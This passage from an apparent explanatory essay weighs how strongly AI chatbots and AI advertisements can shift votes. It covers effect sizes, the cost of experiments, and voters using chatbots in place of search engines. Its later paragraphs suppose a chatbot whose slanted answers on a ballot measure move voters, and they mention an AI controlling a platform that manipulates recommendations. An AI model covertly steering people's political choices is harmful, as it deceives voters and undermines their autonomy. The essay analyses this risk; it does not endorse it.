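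Opposing campaigns may also cancel each other out. If both parties had equally persuasive chatbots, each could change thousands of votes without altering the result. This explains less about 2026, because Democrats mostly avoided AI advertisements. But they ran plenty of ordinary advertising, and their attacks on the AI advertisements may have put some voters off. The AI advertisements could have annoyed about as many people as they persuaded.

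Campaigns could measure how an AI advertisement affects votes by randomly choosing which voters see it, as they already do to test other methods. But small effects require very large experiments. In an evenly divided election, researchers would need about 157,000 voters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point effect, and about 20 million in each group for the 0.044-point effect in the college fees example. Knowing beforehand how people planned to vote would reduce these numbers, but not enough to make a 0.044-point effect practical to measure.

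Such a small effect could still decide a very close race. In a state with three million voters, 0.044 points is about 1,300 votes. At the prices Chen and colleagues paid, showing all of those voters the Meta advertisement and paying for the conversations would cost just under $100,000, which is little for a Senate campaign. However, few races are that close, and a campaign can't know in advance which ones will be. Response rates might also fall as the advertisement reached people less curious about chatbots.

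Slow or undisclosed influence would be even harder to detect. Velez and colleagues had a control group, knew what they had told the chatbot to do and measured opinions every week, yet they could barely distinguish the chatbot's effect from zero. An outsider studying a popular chatbot would have none of these advantages. If its answers gradually moved millions of people by a point, the change would look like an ordinary shift in public opinion.

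This doesn't make hidden influence likely, but evidence from advertisements and bot accounts can't rule it out, and Tadepalli doesn't claim otherwise. For example, he sets aside the possibility that an AI controlling a platform could manipulate its recommendations.

### If chatbots replace search engines

The attention argument only applies when people have little reason to listen, as with a text message from a stranger. People who have just asked a chatbot a question have a reason to read its answer. In *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, Bailey and Torres (2025) expect AI to affect elections because people increasingly use chatbots instead of search engines to find information.

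Campaigns are already trying to influence chatbots' answers. The Jerusalem Post's *US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters* describes efforts to get chatbots to recommend a candidate when voters ask who is best on an issue. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, which encourages people to stand for office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots tell voters about them. His team has built a system for influencing what chatbots say, so he has an interest in making that claim.

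People may be easier to influence on the questions they bring to chatbots. Anthropic found that requests for help comparing options or choosing how to vote were far more common for lower-profile contests, such as judicial elections and ballot measures. People know least about these contests, and canvassers have also had more success with ballot measures than with general elections. The *Mapping* analysis mentions New York Times reports of voters who photographed their ballots and asked a chatbot to help fill them in. If people vote minutes after getting an answer, they have little time to forget it.

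All three numbers in the calculation could therefore rise together. In a hypothetical example, 10% of voters ask a chatbot about a ballot measure while filling in their ballots. Its slanted answer raises support among them by five percentage points, and the effect has no time to fade. The average effect across all voters is 0.10 × 5 × 1 = 0.5 points, more than ten times the effect of the Meta advertisement.

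That example assumes a slanted chatbot, but campaigns don't control a chatbot's answers. They can try to influence the sources it uses, but so can their opponents, and a good chatbot would give both sides. A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have these problems because it controls the answers. Huxiu worries that a single AI could become the place where people search, shop and learn about politics, so that even small effects would give its owner a lot of power.

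Growth in use does not necessarily mean growth in persuasion, however. People who ask a chatbot where to vote or what a judge does may become better informed without changing their preferences. Researchers could test this by randomly encouraging some voters to ask a chatbot about a local ballot measure, then comparing how they and other voters say they voted. Participants would ask their own questions and decide when to stop, so their conversations would be closer to ordinary use than those in a survey.
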